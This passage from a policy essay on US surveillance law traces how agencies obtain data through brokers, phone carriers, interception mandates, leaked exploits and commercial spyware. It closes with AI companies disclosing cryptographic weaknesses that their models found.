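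Section 2702(a)(1) and (2) forbids a company that offers messaging or data storage to the public to divulge the contents of stored communications "to any person or entity". Section 2702(a)(3) forbids the company to divulge its other information about a customer, such as when she logged in, "to any governmental entity". Under subsection (b), the company may release contents to the recipient, with the consent of the sender or recipient, when running the service requires it, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The company may also give police evidence of a crime that it came across by accident.

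Subsection (c) lists exceptions for records. Several match the exceptions for the contents of communications, but (c)(6) lets a company give customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity" without consent, an emergency or a business need. Congress drew the distinction between government and other recipients in section 2703 in 1986 and moved it to section 2702 in the Patriot Act of 2001. Under subsection (d), the Attorney General must report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures. Congress did not ask for a count of the records that companies sell to private buyers.

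Section 2703 sets out the requirements the government must meet to demand each kind of information. The table compares these with what a company may do for a private buyer.

| Information | What the government needs | Private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages stored for 180 days or less | Warrant | Barred without consent or another exception |
| Messages stored for longer | Warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer | Barred without consent or another exception |
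| Most other customer records | Warrant, or a court order based on specific facts | Allowed |
| Name, address, session times, network address, payment details | Subpoena | Allowed |

The rule for older messages is out of date in practice because a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email of any age. To get a court order under section 2703(d), the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. The company can ask the judge to narrow an order that is too burdensome. It must preserve records for 90 days if an agency asks, and it is protected from lawsuits when it obeys a valid order. Under section 2703(c)(3), the government does not have to tell customers when it obtains their records.

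### One record, from provider to broker to agency

Suppose a woman uses a messaging app, and the company logs that her phone connected from outside a clinic at 6:40 one evening. A detective wants the log. He can't get location data with a subpoena, so he needs a court order or, depending on how a court applies *Carpenter*, a warrant. If the company gives him the log without the required order or warrant, her consent, or an emergency, it violates section 2702(a)(3).

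The company then sells a month of logs to a data broker. Section 2702(c)(6) allows the sale because the broker is not a governmental entity, although another privacy law or the company's own promises might forbid it. The broker offers no messaging or storage service to the public, so section 2702 does not stop it from selling the file to the detective's department. Section 2703 does not apply because it limits what the government may require, and the department bought the file.

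The detective now has the record he would have needed a judge's approval to demand. The customer might not have learned of the demand anyway, so the purchase makes little difference to what she knows. But no judge has asked the detective for specific facts, and the company's lawyers have had no chance to object that he wants too much. A court might still decide that the app company had knowingly divulged the record to the government if the company knew that the broker was buying for the police. The company's knowledge would be hard to prove if several brokers had handled the data in between.

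Gilmore (2025), in *Law Enforcement's Use of Commercially Acquired Information*, agrees with the federal agencies that such purchases need no warrant. Gilmore relies on the argument that a purchase is not state action and on *United States v. Jacobsen*, a 1984 case in which employees of a freight company opened a package before federal agents inspected it. Gilmore argues from the case that the government does not invade privacy by looking at something private parties have already exposed. The comparison is limited because the freight employees had opened one damaged package, while brokers assemble data on millions of people in order to sell it, sometimes to the government. Gilmore wants Congress to restrict the brokers' trade before it restricts police purchases, since foreign governments can buy the same data.

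### Kerr's defence and the replies

Scholars have criticised *Miller* and *Smith* heavily, and more than a dozen state supreme courts have rejected the third-party doctrine under their own constitutions. Even Kerr, its best-known defender, thinks the Supreme Court explained it badly. He argues that saying people "assume the risk" of disclosure only restates the result, since they bear that risk only if the Constitution does not protect them. He would treat the doctrine as a rule about consent, under which a person who knowingly shares information has agreed that the recipient may pass it on.

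Kerr's main argument is that without the doctrine, suspects could use third parties to hide the parts of their crimes that police could once observe. Most crimes used to have a public part. A thief had to go out into the street and a drug buyer had to find a dealer, and police could watch them without a warrant and gather enough evidence to get one. Telephones, banks and the internet let people do much of this from home. If the Fourth Amendment covered everything that passed through the companies providing these services, police would need probable cause to see any part of the crime, and would often have no way to establish it. Without a telephone, Smith would have had to drive to McDonough's house to harass her, and an officer could have followed him. The pen register gave police roughly what that officer would have seen. Kerr concedes that this effect is harder to see in *Miller*.

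He also argues that police need to know in advance whether what they plan to do is a search. They can tell where information is, but often not how it got there or who once expected it to stay private.

Murphy (2009), in *The Case Against the Case for Third-Party Doctrine*, doubted that many offenders plan so carefully, since they are often poor, badly educated and drunk or high. Many crimes also cannot be committed remotely. Of more than 14 million arrests in the United States in 2007, 1.4 million were for driving under the influence and 1.3 million for assault. Murphy accepted that a warrant rule would make online crimes such as child pornography harder to investigate, but attributed the difficulty more to the number of offenders than to criminals hiding what they would once have done in public.

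Murphy's best point is that third parties usually create evidence. A caller leaves records that a man loitering outside a house does not. The police in *Smith* also had a description of the robber and had traced a car by its number plate, so they probably had enough for a warrant anyway. A rule that always required a warrant would be just as clear as the third-party doctrine. Neither scholar measured how often suspects use third parties to hide their crimes, so the size of the effect Kerr describes is unknown.

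Jim Harper objected to the doctrine's reach in the Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine*. Internet providers, search engines and payment companies log a large part of daily life, he wrote, and the doctrine lets police look at those logs without a warrant. Orin Kerr thought they disagreed about the purpose of the Fourth Amendment. In a reply that appears in the Technology Liberation Front's *Orin Kerr Not an Empty Vessel and Not Responsive to My Point* (2008), he said he saw the amendment as a doctrine of criminal procedure, while Harper saw it as a way of ensuring a free society. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Third Party Doctrine, and What Does the Fourth Amendment Do?*, Kerr defended his reading as a description of the consensus among judges, which *Carpenter* later weakened.

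Kerr responded to fears of abuse by arguing that other protections fill the gap, including statutes, the confidentiality of conversations with lawyers and priests, and resistance from the companies themselves. In 2006, for example, the Justice Department demanded two months of users' searches from several search engines. Google fought the demand in court, and the judge cut it to 50,000 website addresses with no user queries. But Kerr acknowledged that phone companies had helped the NSA collect call records, "quite possibly in violation of statutory privacy laws".

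These protections are much weaker when the government buys data from a broker. Google had a commercial reason to fight the subpoena because it feared losing its users' trust, but a broker has no users and so lacks that reason to resist.

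## Data brokers and outsourced collection, 1994 to 2015

The first data brokers that sold to police on a large scale built their files mostly from government records. Deeds, court judgments, vehicle registrations and professional licences were already open to anyone who visited the right office, but the records were spread across hundreds of offices. In 1994 Congress restricted one of these sources with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which lets state motor vehicle offices release personal details only for listed purposes, including use by any government agency carrying out its functions. A company that obtained the records lawfully could resell them for any listed purpose, so police could get them from the state or from a broker.

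### ChoicePoint

Equifax, a credit reporting agency, spun off ChoicePoint in 1997. ChoicePoint then bought dozens of smaller firms that dealt in court records, tenant screening, drug tests and police reports. Its main product for investigators, AutoTrackXP, searched more than 17 billion records. A sample report listed a person's Social Security number, past addresses, vehicles, bankruptcies and court judgments, along with details of relatives and neighbours. An officer who had only a first name or part of an address could get a profile within minutes, according to *In re*, a history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, of its complaint against the company.

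In *Big Brother's Little Helpers*, Hoofnagle (2004) examined more than 1,500 documents that nine federal agencies had released under the Freedom of Information Act. ChoicePoint had built a website for police, and the FBI had a secret contract with the company to develop a prototype service. Many of the contracts had gone to a broker without competitive bidding. Hoofnagle found almost no sign that agencies checked what their employees looked up.

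He called the arrangement an "end-run" around the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act requires a federal agency that keeps files on people to publish a notice describing the files, and generally to let people see and correct their own records, although agencies can claim exemptions for police files. ChoicePoint had no such duties. Hoofnagle (2005), in *After the Breach*, gave California legislators a clearer example. Police normally needed a court order or a grand jury subpoena for a full credit report, but they could buy much of the same information in an AutoTrackXP report without either. This was workaround purchasing, whereas a department that bought courthouse records was mainly paying for speed, since it could have collected them itself.

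Hoofnagle concluded that legislators should stop distinguishing between commercial and government collection. The state is usually bound by stricter rules because it can arrest people, but he thought this reason failed once companies were supplying it with data. Private buyers could also do serious harm. In February 2005 ChoicePoint admitted selling information on at least 145,000 Americans to identity thieves. It then stopped selling Social Security numbers to many small businesses, but kept selling full reports to large companies and about 7,000 law enforcement agencies. Law enforcement sales were only about 5% of its business, so banning them would probably have left most of the database in place.

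### Seisint and MATRIX

Hank Asher founded the firm that created AutoTrack, which ChoicePoint bought in 2000, and then started a second company, Seisint, in Boca Raton, Florida. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Seisint used its records to compile a list of 120,000 people with a high "terrorism factor" and gave it to the FBI, the immigration service, the Secret Service and Florida's state police. The system reportedly picked out five of the hijackers without identifying information from federal investigators, according to *The Multi-State Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange (MATRIX) Pilot Project* (Krouse 2004), a report for Congress. This was a weak test, because the FBI had published the hijackers' names within days and anyone writing scoring rules afterwards could fit them to men already known. Even if that account is accurate, the list had 24,000 names for each hijacker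 the system picked out.

In 2002, police officials from several states who wanted a shared search system adopted Seisint's technology under the name MATRIX. The Justice Department gave the project $4 million in December 2002. A month later Asher and Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on it, and in July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added $8 million. Investigators could search 3.9 billion public records with as little as part of a number plate, then chart a suspect's associates or assemble a photo line-up. The system also drew on the states' own driver and criminal records, but it excluded telephone logs, bank balances and credit card numbers.

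States initially had to put their data in a central database at Seisint, and doing so may have violated some states' privacy laws. By August 2004, 11 of the 16 participating states had dropped out. The project's board had by then decided to let each state keep its own data. The DHS Privacy Office's *Report to the Public Concerning the Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange* (2006) found that the board adopted a privacy policy four months after launch and did not require audits until May 2004. Only three states are known to have audited themselves. Of the cases that investigators worked on with the system, 2.6% involved terrorism, and most of the rest involved fraud, robbery and other ordinary crime.

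The Privacy Office nevertheless defended MATRIX as a faster way to search records that police could already get without a subpoena or court order. It denied that the project mined data for suspicious patterns. Its account is fair for the later system, but not for the scored list that had helped sell it. A Seisint executive said the company had dropped the scoring.

In July 2004, Reed Elsevier announced that LexisNexis, its legal and business information division, would buy Seisint for $775 million (*Acquisition of Seisint*, 2004). The sale closed that September, and the states' shared access to Seisint's search tool ended in April 2005. Florida and Ohio then signed their own agreements with LexisNexis and kept using the tool on their own data. Public concern had stopped the network between states, but the technology's commercial market was much larger than MATRIX, which received $12 million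 in federal grants. In 2008 Reed Elsevier also agreed to buy ChoicePoint for $4.1 billion, bringing the two products Asher had started under one owner.

### Total Information Awareness

Meanwhile, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was working on a more ambitious system called Total Information Awareness, a research programme to search government and commercial records for patterns that might reveal a planned attack. It became a public controversy in 2002, partly because it was headed by John Poindexter, a former national security adviser whose Iran-Contra convictions had been overturned on appeal. Congress first barred the use of the system against Americans, then cut off its funding in September 2003.

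The American Civil Liberties Union's *Data Mining Moves Into the States* argued that the Pentagon programme's ideas had reappeared in MATRIX. The ideas were similar, but the dates don't support a claim that one programme became the other. State police had begun planning MATRIX in May 2002, and both federal grants came before Congress ended the Pentagon programme. Seisint had built its technology independently, for paying customers. Florida officials also pointed out that MATRIX did not search private records such as mailing lists and credit histories.

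Parts of the Pentagon programme appear to have continued inside government. The 2003 law that ended it allowed work to continue on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" used in counterterrorism with a foreign connection, and described that work in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two components had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters. One, renamed Basketball, was the prototype system meant to join the various tools together. The other, renamed Topsail, was software to help analysts anticipate attacks. Harris traced contracts and staff, which is good evidence that the research survived, but he did not show that anyone ran the full system on Americans' records.

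### The 2006 audit

The ChoicePoint sale to identity thieves and a similar breach at LexisNexis led members of Congress to ask what data federal agencies were buying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, answered in *Personal Information* (2006). It reviewed the fiscal 2005 contracts of the Justice Department, DHS, the State Department and the Social Security Administration, examined documents from five brokers, and visited three of them. It compared the agencies' and brokers' practices with the Fair Information Practices, eight principles behind many privacy laws.

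| Buyer | Contract value, fiscal 2005 |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | about $19 million |
| – FBI | $11,248,000 |
| – Drug Enforcement Administration | $4,283,000 |
| – Marshals Service | $1,661,000 |
| Department of Homeland Security | about $9 million |
| – Immigration and Customs Enforcement | $4,389,000 |
| – Customs and Border Protection | $2,375,000 |
| Social Security Administration | about $1.3 million |
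| State Department | about $569,000 |
| Total, four agencies | about $30 million |

These figures are contract values that the agencies supplied and GAO did not verify, so actual spending may have differed. Some contracts also covered legal research, and agencies could not separate that spending from spending on personal data. The total leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies outside the four departments, and state and local police. About 91% of the planned spending was for law enforcement or counterterrorism. The FBI used broker data to find suspects' aliases, relatives and assets, and its Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force used it to search for foreign terrorists and their supporters. Customs officers at the border sent vehicles' plate numbers to a broker, which returned the registration details for checking against government databases.

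GAO found that agencies generally followed four of the principles. They mostly looked up people already under investigation and their associates, confirmed broker data from other sources, kept to their stated purposes and protected the data with passwords. But GAO based this finding on the agencies' own accounts of their practices. Agencies did worse on telling the public what they collected and why, letting people see and correct it, and holding their staff to account.

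Agencies had two legal arguments for not telling the public that they used data brokers. The first was that brokers ran their databases for many customers, so the databases were not government record systems under the Privacy Act. The second was that an employee who only searched a database was not "maintaining" its contents. When search results were added to a government file, the public notice for that file usually did not mention the brokers. One immigration notice listed the individuals concerned as the only source of information, although officials also obtained court records from brokers. GAO's findings largely confirm Hoofnagle's account of how agencies avoided the Privacy Act, and suggest that ambiguous White House guidance was partly responsible.

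Several agencies used "cloaked logging" to stop brokers from monitoring their searches, since a broker's staff might otherwise learn whom police were investigating. The agencies generally did not review the searches either, because the usage reports they received were mainly for checking costs. In most offices, then, neither the broker nor the agency was checking for misuse, such as an employee looking up a former spouse. The FBI's terrorist tracking task force was an exception and logged every search. GAO recommended that the agencies keep and review such logs, and they generally agreed with its recommendations.

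### Phone companies after September 2001

Brokers sold to the government through fairly ordinary contracts, many from standard federal purchasing lists. The NSA dealt with phone companies much less formally. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the agency to intercept international calls and emails without court orders when it suspected that one party had links to terrorism, and to collect records of domestic calls in bulk. *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* (The New York Times, 2005) revealed the eavesdropping and reported that it rested on classified legal opinions about the president's powers. In May 2006 *USA Today* described the collection of domestic call records. The former head of Qwest, a phone company in the western states, then said through his lawyer that Qwest had refused to take part because the government offered no warrant or other legal process.

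Other companies had accepted letters. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, the letters all stated that the president had authorised the activity, and all but one stated that the Attorney General had judged it lawful. The other cited the White House counsel instead. FISA already protected companies that held a proper certification. But the government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court, so the companies could not show judges what they had received. The committee thought it unfair to make them face dozens of lawsuits without a defence.

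Opponents replied that immunity would make companies less likely to question future government requests. In February 2008 Bush let a temporary surveillance law expire rather than accept an extension without immunity. Lederman (2008) argued in *Debunking the FISA/PAA Myths* that if the lapse endangered the country, as the president's supporters claimed, Bush's veto threat was unconscionable.

Congress granted the immunity in July 2008. A judge had to dismiss a suit over help given between September 2001 and January 2007 if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written assurance of this kind, unless the certification lacked substantial evidence. The judge did not have to decide whether the surveillance was legal. A federal court in San Francisco dismissed the cases in 2009. The best-known suit against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*, also ended without a ruling on legality,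 in 2022. When a privacy group asked for records of the lobbying over immunity, the Justice Department tried to withhold them. *The Blob that Passed Telecom Immunity*, a critical blog post by emptywheel, quotes a court filing in which the department called its contacts with Congress "part of a collaborative effort" to revise FISA.

The law professor Jon Michaels argued in *All the President's Spies* (2008) that intelligence agencies turned to companies partly because companies could sometimes gather and share information under fewer legal restrictions. He also argued that officials preferred informal "handshake" agreements because these kept Congress and the courts from learning of the arrangements. His other examples included FedEx and Western Union. He proposed that companies help bring such arrangements to the attention of Congress and the courts. His account fits the phone companies and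 the earlier Project SHAMROCK well. It fits the brokers less well, because their contracts were mostly on the official record and the missing safeguard was public notice.

### The bulk phone records programme

In May 2006, the secret FISA court began ordering phone companies to hand over call records, which the government had previously collected through informal agreements. The orders relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that all the records were relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which ones would reveal a terrorist's contacts. They also relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, although that case concerned a single man's phone.

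The companies sent the NSA the numbers, times and lengths of calls every day, but not the conversations. An analyst could search the database only with a number reasonably suspected of links to terrorism, and could then trace its contacts up to three steps away. If each number had been in touch with 75 others, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers. In 2009 the government told the FISA court that the NSA had also been checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard. The court tightened its supervision but let the programme continue. Formal orders had given judges a way to catch violations, but they took almost three years to learn of this one, and the public still did not know about it.

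In June 2013 *The Guardian* published one of the orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported in January 2014 that it could find no case in which the programme's records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of the board also thought the programme was unlawful. Defenders answered that the records helped rule out domestic links to foreign plots. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 did not authorise the programme, because Congress could not have meant "relevant" to cover nearly everyone's calls.

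### After the USA FREEDOM Act

The following month, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The government now had to name a specific target, such as a phone number, and persuade the FISA court that the target was reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. The companies would search their own files and hand over the records of the target and everyone in contact with it. The Act did not require them to keep records longer than they already did.

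The new system still produced many records. The government reported receiving about 151 million in 2016 from 42 targets, 534 million in 2017 from 40 targets, and 434 million in 2018 from 11 targets. These counts include duplicates, but they show how far a search can spread when it covers everyone a target has called. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the Act since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no authority to hold and it could not separate those from the rest. It shut the programme down in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The oversight board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have.

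The end of the NSA's phone records programme is the clearest case in the period of a restricted capability shrinking, and the programme's low value contributed as much as the law did. But phone companies still held the records, and drug investigators had their own way to get them. *The New York Times* revealed in 2013 that, under a programme called Hemisphere, the government paid AT&T to station employees with anti-drug units, where they searched call records going back to 1987 in response to subpoenas that no judge had to approve. Hemisphere began in 2007, so it was not a substitute for the NSA's programme, and the USA FREEDOM Act did not end it. In November 2023 Senator Ron Wyden told the Attorney General that it was still running under a new name, Data Analytical Services, and that the White House drug policy office had given it more than $6 million.

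## Interception access and hacking tools that spread, 1994 to 2026

Phone companies could answer Hemisphere's subpoenas from call records they already kept, but live calls were harder to supply. In the early 1990s phone companies were installing digital switches and selling call forwarding, and the FBI told Congress that its agents were losing the ability to carry out wiretaps that judges had approved under Title III. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to build networks that police can tap.

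A carrier must be able to single out one customer's calls, along with the numbers dialled and received, and deliver them to an agency at another location without the customer noticing. The agency needs a court order or other legal authority, and it may not dictate how the carrier designs its equipment. The carrier need not decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network.

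The main safeguard, section 105, is meant to ensure that an interception on a carrier's premises can start only with legal authority and the active help of a carrier employee. Critics objected that a function built for secret listening would also be useful to anyone who broke into it.

### The Athens exchanges

That happened in Greece, where CALEA did not apply. Around August 2004 someone planted software in the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier. It switched on interception modules that Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer, had built into its exchanges for police use. The modules then copied calls on about 100 phones to 14 prepaid phones, where the intruders could record them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), the targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officers, activists and journalists.

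Schneier noted in *More on Greek Wiretapping* that the intruders had got past the modules' authorisation checks. Vodafone's exchanges had the modules but not Ericsson's optional control software, which might have revealed rogue taps, according to The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* (2007). Ericsson's technicians found the planted code in early 2005 while investigating undelivered text messages.

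Vodafone's chief executive, George Koronias, ordered his staff to remove the code, saying later that "the company had to react". The removal probably warned the intruders before police could trace the 14 phones. On 9 March 2005 a 38-year-old electrical engineer, Costas Tsalikidis, died in his Athens apartment, apparently by suicide. The prime minister learned of the taps the next day. Investigators worked out how the taps operated and whose phones they reached, but not who was responsible. A Greek judge issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former official at the US embassy, but no court has settled who did it.

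The intruders broke in and used a wiretapping system that Ericsson had already supplied because governments expected police to be able to tap phones. The carrier was running the system without the software that would have monitored it.

### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into several US phone and internet companies. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. In November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about requests that law enforcement made under court orders. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected companies. China denied involvement.

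The wiretap information may have been the most valuable data the hackers copied, since a foreign intelligence service could use a list of the phone numbers the FBI is tapping to learn which of its agents are under suspicion. But investigators have not said publicly that the hackers turned on the carriers' interception systems to listen to calls, as the intruders in Athens did. Officials said the hackers got in through known flaws in network equipment.

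CALEA therefore explains only part of the damage. The hackers would probably have broken in without it, and carriers keep call records for their own purposes. Before 1994, carriers already knew whom police were tapping because they helped with the taps. The law added a standard electronic system for handling wiretap requests, in networks where an intruder could reach it from abroad.

The government responded by recommending the technology that had frustrated its own wiretaps. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents even the carrier from reading a message. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling in November 2025, under a new chairman, but carriers must still provide interception access.

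### Tools taken from the state

Governments also break into devices directly, using exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorised access a crime for companies and private individuals, but exempts lawfully authorised investigative and intelligence work. An intelligence agency can therefore develop and use exploits that a private user could go to prison for using.

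The NSA had an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue, which it reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a fix that many users had not installed. In May, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, locking files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanding payment. British hospitals had to cancel appointments. In June, Russia-linked hackers used EternalBlue in another destructive attack, NotPetya.

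Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got EternalBlue, but the known facts point to theft or careless handling rather than an attempt by a company or agency to get round a restriction. The rules mattered earlier, when the exemption let the NSA hold the exploit and a White House procedure for deciding which flaws to report let it keep the underlying flaw secret, leaving Windows users exposed.

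Private contractors now build many of these tools, so the tools can also leak from companies. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the private firms that became Trenchant, the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). He rose to general manager, and in October 2025 he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker.

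The company had intended the software only for the US government and select allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams signed contracts with the broker that provided for an initial payment and further payments for technical support. A prosecutor put the sales at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, while Williams's employer lost $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. MeriTalk reported that the Treasury Department sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, the same day and said the broker had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

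This was ordinary theft, which Williams blamed on burnout, depression and money problems, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The rule that kept the tools among allies helps explain why a Russian broker would pay an insider for them, but it was not why Williams sold them.

How another set of tools spread is less clear. In 2025 Google's researchers tracked Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, through three users: first a customer of an unnamed surveillance company, then suspected Russian spies who used it against Ukrainians, and finally criminals who used it to steal cryptocurrency from Chinese speakers. Rocky Cole of iVerify, a phone security company, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Two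 former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit, in a report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Nobody has shown that Williams sold the kit.

The White House may soon let more private firms use such tools. *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (Larson, 2026) describes an August 2026 memorandum meant to let businesses spy on or sabotage certain foreign actors. The memorandum contains few details, but if the government carries it out, companies would share part of the exemption that has so far belonged to the state, and more of them would hold exploits that could be stolen.

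### NSO Group

Most governments have no equivalent of the NSA, but they can buy spyware from private companies that secretly takes over a phone and copies its contents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that about 100 countries have access to such tools. The best known is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Researchers have found it on the phones of journalists, activists and people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the *Washington Post* contributor murdered in 2018.

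The FBI tested NSO Group's Pegasus spyware in late 2020 and the first half of 2021, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). In November 2021, only months after those tests, the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the firms it names. Applications to export to NSO face a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021).

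When WhatsApp sued NSO for hacking its users, NSO argued that it was acting for foreign governments and shared their immunity from lawsuits. An American appeals court rejected the argument in 2021, so people whom a foreign state has spied on may be able to sue the supplier even when they cannot sue the state. NSO is now appealing an order that bars it from hacking WhatsApp. It still wants American customers. It has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020, and it recently made David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, its chairman.

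### Executive Order 14093 and the Paragon contract

In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the government or significant risks of misuse by foreign governments. Each agency decides for itself whether a product poses these risks. Agencies can still hack with tools they build themselves, and an agency head can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances. The order does not apply to state and local police or private buyers.

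The order's first public test involved Graphite, made by Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel. Graphite can get into a phone and its encrypted messages without the owner clicking on anything. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary on 27 September 2024, and the White House had it suspended on 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. In December the press reported that AE Industrial Partners, an American investment firm, had bought Paragon for $500 million. ICE revived the contract in August 2025.

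Meanwhile, WhatsApp had found about 90 users targeted with Paragon's Graphite, including journalists and activists, and researchers had confirmed cases in Italy. Paragon said it had ended its Italian contracts because the authorities declined its help in finding out whether they had used the tool against a journalist.

Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the deal an end run around the order, because the order bans spyware under foreign control and Paragon's new owner was American. The timing is consistent with his view. But a $2 million contract is a poor reason for a $500 million purchase, though the investors may have hoped for much more federal business. Ownership is also only one of the order's tests. Evidence that foreign governments have misused a product counts against it whoever owns the vendor, and a vendor that cancels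 abusive contracts can cite that in its favour. The order may well have made an American owner more attractive, but nothing public shows that it caused the sale.

ICE closed out the contract on 20 January 2026. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of a commercial spyware tool against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations, and had certified that this complied with the order. He didn't name the tool. Access Now, a digital rights group, identified it as Paragon's, but the Department of Homeland Security told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its buyer (*DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). The department would not say whether ICE could still get Paragon's tools through someone else. In July Senator Gary Peters was still asking ICE to explain its purchase (CBS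 News, *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*).

The order remains in force, and President Trump has not announced its repeal. Outsiders can't check that agencies obey it, because they don't know what software ICE uses, against whom, or whether agents get a warrant first. ICE would normally need a warrant to search the contents of a phone in the United States, even using software written by someone else, because it would be doing the search itself.

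### Weaknesses found in company laboratories

Governments used to build up secret knowledge about codes. In the early 1970s, British intelligence worked out the principle of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics found it independently a few years later. When IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974, the NSA already knew of it and asked them to keep it secret. Outside academics published the method more than a decade later.

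In December 2026 the knowledge passed from companies to the government. On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

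The companies' researchers were checking what new models could do. They had no need to steal anything, and no rule had pushed the work out of government. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported weaker results in July. Those covered HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because the world was already replacing its older encryption and could test the new schemes before relying on them.

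These discoveries show that a private laboratory can now reach an important code-breaking result before the state announces one, and that the company then makes the first decisions about it. The companies' statement cites no legal duty to report. In September, OpenAI had also limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The government has been seeking closer ties with these companies, and a June memorandum told national security agencies to help guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

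Telling the government first is awkward because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret. This time it publicly urged everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, but it now knows more about those weaknesses than the people whose systems are exposed.

Secrecy may not last long. The companies acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her point is a better argument for continuing research than for publishing the methods now, since a few months' delay gives defenders time to switch encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027. Changing the encryption will not protect messages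 that someone has already intercepted and stored.

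## Face recognition and licence-plate readers, 2008 to 2026

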